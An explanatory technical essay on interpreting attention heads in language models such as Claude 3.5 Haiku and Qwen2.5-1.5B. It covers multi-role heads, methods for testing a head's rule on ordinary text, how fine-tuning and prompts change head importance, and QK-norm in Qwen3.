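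*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head with several roles. Its main role is to raise the score of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". On ordinary text, it also promoted acronyms of earlier words and numbers larger than an earlier one. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes, ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which of its functions was needed.

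### Three behaviours in one head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool for studying attention heads on a broad sample of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows where a head attends in many passages and uses QK attribution to show which features in the query and key produce a high attention score.

Earlier work on how the model tracks line length had already identified one of the heads, which attends from a line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on other text it also connects the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head also connects the parts of years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and three more digits. In "1776", it attends from "776" to "1".

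To check whether these behaviours were separate, the researchers recorded the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. The researchers also read more passages, which supported the same division. Few examples fell outside it, though they don't give a rate.

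The description of the third behaviour was still wrong for the latest years in its range. The attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A rule covering the whole range would be wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years. Those 13 probably appear in modern text far more often than most medieval years, so the rule's error rate on ordinary text could be well above 1.3 per cent.

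### When the test shows a special case

A head can also have a single role that is broader than its name. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that pick out the right option in a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, and none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question.

They examined the head on a multiple-choice question, and also on a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query contained features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. The head then copied that content. Principal component analysis did not help, because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud.

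The features differed in each case, which might suggest several behaviours. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to similar directions. These also stood for relevant content of some kind, although the features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. If a head treats different features as the same thing, counting them separately exaggerates its number of roles, which could also affect the 90 per cent estimate for GPT-2 Small.

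Luger and colleagues suspect this head has a single behaviour, but they aren't convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and the description "attends to relevant content" is too vague to test because almost any token could count as relevant after the fact. Researchers found the select-and-copy heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B using multiple-choice questions, but these heads may also have a more general role.

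Induction heads can also do more than a test with repeated random tokens would show. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs ordinary induction, which such a test would detect, but it also attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The matching features represent the vowel sound at the end of a line.

### The city that doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues found a rule for another head that works very well on sentences written to test it. Each of their 185 sentences listed five cities as "all cities in" a country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored where the cities are would do this about 20 per cent of the time if the foreign city's position varied.

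The head's vectors also fit the rule. The researchers subtracted the average over countries or cities from each vector, then compared each country's query with the cities' keys. The average cosine similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

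However, the rule explained only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some passages with strong attention weren't about places, and in others all the places were in the same region. One passage about a trip to Zambia looked like a complete exception at first, because the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87.

QK attribution showed a Zambian feature at the word "a", written there by an earlier head that had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they used "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka support the rule, but the rule doesn't explain why "Ivory Coast" gets about three times the median.

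Without the QK attribution, the rule would have seemed to fail in this case. A rule about words can therefore fail where one about features would succeed. The same could happen with induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because earlier layers add information about other words to each token's vector.

### Using HeadVis on another model

The open-source release contains the part of HeadVis that runs in a browser and a specification for connecting it to a model. To use it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, users have to build a program that calculates the statistics for each head and saves attention patterns over a dataset, and a server that computes QK and OV attributions on request. They can do without the server if they calculate the results they want beforehand, because the browser part looks for saved results first.

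The release lacks two useful functions. Users can't type in their own text, which the researchers needed to do for their custom sentences about places. Users also can't rank all the heads by how much they attend from one chosen token to another, which is how the researchers found the source of the Zambian feature. Luger and colleagues also provide an online version with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B.

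The attributions also need a set of features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features. The autoencoders available for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct cover only four of its layers. Saving attention patterns for all 336 heads requires no autoencoder.

### How to test a strategy on ordinary text

The test starts with a rule that specifies exactly when it applies and what it predicts. For head 19-3, an adaptive induction head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rule might be "If the current token has occurred at least twice before with different successors, the head attends most to the successor whose preceding words have the longest match with the most recent words." The rule makes no prediction when two successors tie for the longest match or when the token has occurred only once before.

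The researcher next applies the rule to randomly chosen passages that were not used to form it. Passages chosen for their strong attention would bias the results, because they show the head only where it is most active. The researcher writes down the predicted successor at every token where the rule applies, then runs the model. Many of these cases will be easy, since the best match is often also the latest occurrence. The researcher should therefore report separate results for cases where the best match is neither the first nor the latest occurrence.

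The rule can fail by predicting attention that doesn't occur, or by predicting nothing where the head attends strongly. Kissane and colleagues checked for both errors in a two-layer model, testing whether a feature responded when a token that had come before "board" occurred again. Its strong responses almost always fitted this description, but some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that fitted the description but produced no response.

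The failure rate would be 68 divided by the number of cases that fitted the description, since the head was not expected to respond to most of the million tokens. Kissane and colleagues read all 68 cases and concluded that "board" was a poor prediction in each, often because the text better supported another word. This explanation is reasonable, but it adds an exception to the original rule, and the revised rule would need testing on new text.

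A rule can be right whenever it applies and still describe very little of what the head does. One measure of its coverage uses $c_{t,j}$, the length of what the head adds at token $t$ from token $j$. If $P$ is the set of token pairs that the rule predicted correctly, its coverage is

$$\frac{\sum_{(t,j)\in P} c_{t,j}}{\sum_t \sum_{j\ge 2} c_{t,j}}$$

The sum in the denominator leaves out the first token, which is usually an attention sink. Suppose the rule applies at 4,000 of 100,000 tokens and is right at 3,200 of them, a success rate of 80 per cent. But if those 3,200 pairs account for only a quarter of the head's contributions, the other three quarters are still unexplained.

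Another way to measure coverage is to look at the tokens whose predictions depend most on the head. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* replaces a head's output with its average and collects the 1,000 tokens whose predictions get worst. It then sorts these tokens by pattern, such as matching brackets or common phrases, and names the head after the pattern that explains the largest share. The full breakdown is much more informative than the name, because a head can be called a "bracket head" when brackets explain 30 per cent of the tokens, other patterns explain another 30 per cent, and the remaining 40 per cent are unexplained.

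Finally, the researcher can edit some of the passages so that the rule predicts a change. If the rule predicts that swapping two contexts will move the head's attention from one successor to another, the attention weights should shift that way in most cases. This helps detect rules that succeed only because the predicted token attracts attention for another reason.

### What happens after further training

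The Instruct and Math versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B started from the base model's parameters, so head 19-3 was initially identical in all three. Further training may have changed what it does. The same three select-and-copy heads were among the best in the base and Instruct versions, which is some evidence that those heads are stable.

*Thinking Sparks!* reports larger changes in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate written solutions to mathematical problems. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had it generate several solutions to each problem and trained it to favour those that scored better than the others. Every 100 steps, the researchers estimated which heads mattered most when the model began to solve a competition problem. They call a head "emergent" if it is in this group after training but not before.

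Supervised fine-tuning produced 34 emergent heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. GRPO on the same problems produced 19. During GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the group, and the group's size rose and fell with the model's reward.

The researchers then zeroed or rescaled some of the fine-tuning heads. They also rescaled a group of GRPO heads from a separate training run, which had emerged after 100 steps of practice on the word problems in GSM8K. The table gives the scores on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC, and on MATH, a set of 500 problems:

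| Change to the model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning heads set to zero | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning heads multiplied by 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads (GSM8K run) multiplied by 0.5 | 3.33 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| GRPO heads (GSM8K run) multiplied by 1.3 | 3.33 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

Zeroing the fine-tuning heads ruined the model's performance on all three tests. The number of heads zeroed was about five according to the original table's caption, but about ten according to the main text. The rescaling results are harder to interpret because both weakening and strengthening the GRPO heads raised the MATH score and lowered the AIME score, so we can't say that these heads simply help with one test and hinder the other. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a fall from 13.3 to 3.33 is a loss of three problems.

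Fine-tuning probably did not create these heads' functions. The scores in the first row match those of the model before fine-tuning, so the researchers appear to have made the changes to that model. If so, the heads were already essential before they "emerged", and fine-tuning only moved them into the group with the highest estimated importance. A head just below the cutoff could enter that group after a small change.

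The prompts also differed between the two models. The researchers analysed the model before training using openings typical of its own answers, such as "To determine", and the trained model using openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may have emerged because of the new wording. Running both models on both sets of openings would separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

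Zeroing heads identified with TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, also lowered test scores, so the damage isn't specific to reasoning heads. It reduced the AMC score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 38.5 to 3.42. In a version of the model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, it reduced the scores on all four tests to zero, while zeroing that version's own emergent heads lowered its AMC score only from 66.2 to 59.0. The comparisons don't include random heads from the same layers. Heads from layer 0 could explain such a collapse if a group contained them, because removing heads there can do general damage. One of the emergent heads listed for fine-tuning, 0-8, is in that layer.

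These experiments measure how important a head is, which can change while its strategy stays the same. A more direct test would be to run the sequences of repeated chunks through the base, Instruct and Math versions and compare how head 19-3 divides its attention among the successors in each version.

### What happens when the prompt changes

The instructions in a prompt can also change which heads appear to matter. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding heads responsible for social bias in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts asked the model to choose between two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A program labelled the response unfair if the model chose either group. The method scored each of the model's 784 heads by how strongly its output pointed in a direction typical of the response.

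Alam compared the heads' scores on prompts that asked for a direct answer with their scores on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correlation was only 0.29 or 0.49, depending on how Alam defined the direction. These figures are corrected for noise, but they rest on nine unfair step-by-step responses, and Alam offers them only as a rough indication. The scores also use at most the first 64 tokens of a response, which covers a direct answer but only the beginning of a longer chain of reasoning. A head could therefore follow the same rule in both styles and get different scores because the model was at a different stage of answering.

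A larger experiment in the same study gives better evidence that prompts matter. Heads that scored highly for unfair responses also appeared to respond to short answers, with a correlation of −0.95 between the scores for unfairness and response length. To test this, Alam asked the same 60 questions in four styles, including one that required a single short sentence and another that required a detailed explanation. The style of the prompt explained 64 per cent of the variation in the score of the ten selected heads across all the responses, while length explained only 1 per cent of the variation among the short-sentence responses.

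The correlation with length had therefore come mostly from differences between prompts. A study of induction heads could make the same mistake if it pooled several kinds of text. A head might seem to follow the matching context only because one kind of text produces both more matches and more attention to recent tokens. Calculating the matching share separately for each kind of text would reveal this.

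The effect of a head's output may also depend on the prompt it came from. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the cases tested, removing a head's output harmed a computation, restoring it repaired the damage, and a probe could read the task from it. Quirke then inserted these outputs into other prompts to see whether the models would carry out the original computation there. In the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full test, no output transferred the computation cleanly. The outputs either did nothing or had broad effects that the controls also produced.

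The same method transferred known function vectors, but only into prompts that didn't specify a task, so it may be less sensitive when the new prompt already specifies a different one. The result limits how far the heads' role can be described as a self-contained instruction that works anywhere, though it doesn't rule out that they had a role in the original computation.

### Adaptive heads in other models

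Saanum and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four models had induction heads that came to favour successors from the matching context. The models also had context-matching heads. Zeroing these heads worsened the models' predictions and made the induction heads less likely to attend to the right context.

This replication makes it unlikely that adaptive induction heads are peculiar to Qwen2.5. A head's number doesn't help to find its equivalent in another family, because models from different families don't share their initial parameters, so head 19-3 in one has no particular counterpart in another. The replication uses the same artificial sequences, so it extends the result to other models but not to other text. Saanum and colleagues describe the test on ordinary sentences only for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

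Qwen3-0.6B is an especially useful comparison because its attention heads compute their scores differently. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of technical reports on open models, quotes the Qwen3 report as saying that the new models drop the query, key and value biases of Qwen2 and add QK-norm to keep training stable. QK-norm rescales each query and key before their dot product. For a query $q$ with $d$ numbers, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the rescaled version as

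$$\hat q = \gamma_q \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i q_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma_q$ is a learned vector and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Keys have the same formula with their own learned vector.

In Qwen2.5, doubling the length of a query vector doubles all of its scores and concentrates the head's attention on the best matches. QK-norm removes this effect because it gives the long and short versions of the query almost the same length. If QK-norm's learned vectors were all ones and each head had 128 numbers, no score could exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. A perfectly matching key would then get about 82,000 times the weight of a key at right angles to the query. In a short text, the perfect match could still get nearly all the attention, but with 32,767 keys at right angles to the query, it would get only 71 per cent. The learned vectors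 can raise the limit on scores. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) finds that QK-norm can reduce performance on long texts.

Scripts written for Qwen2.5 need changing before they will work on Qwen3. A QK-score calculated from the raw query and key would leave out Qwen3's rescaling, which can change the ranking of the options. *Cracks in the Foundation* describes separate learned rescaling vectors for each head, while *QK-Normed MLA* says that common implementations share one across heads. The size of the stored array shows which applies to a given model.

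Removing the biases simplifies the analysis in other ways. Zero ablation no longer removes a value bias, so it should differ less from mean ablation, although a head's average output can still be far from zero. The expanded attention score has four terms in Qwen2.5, but only the one that compares the contents of two tokens remains in Qwen3. The rotation in this term still depends on the distance between the tokens, so heads in Qwen3 can also attend more to recent tokens.

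Qwen3-0.6B has adaptive induction heads but no query and key biases, so heads can follow the matching context without these biases. The biases may still matter for other strategies, such as favouring the previous repetition of a phrase, as head 1 in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B does. Running the same repeated phrase through Qwen3-0.6B would test whether a head can do this without the biases.
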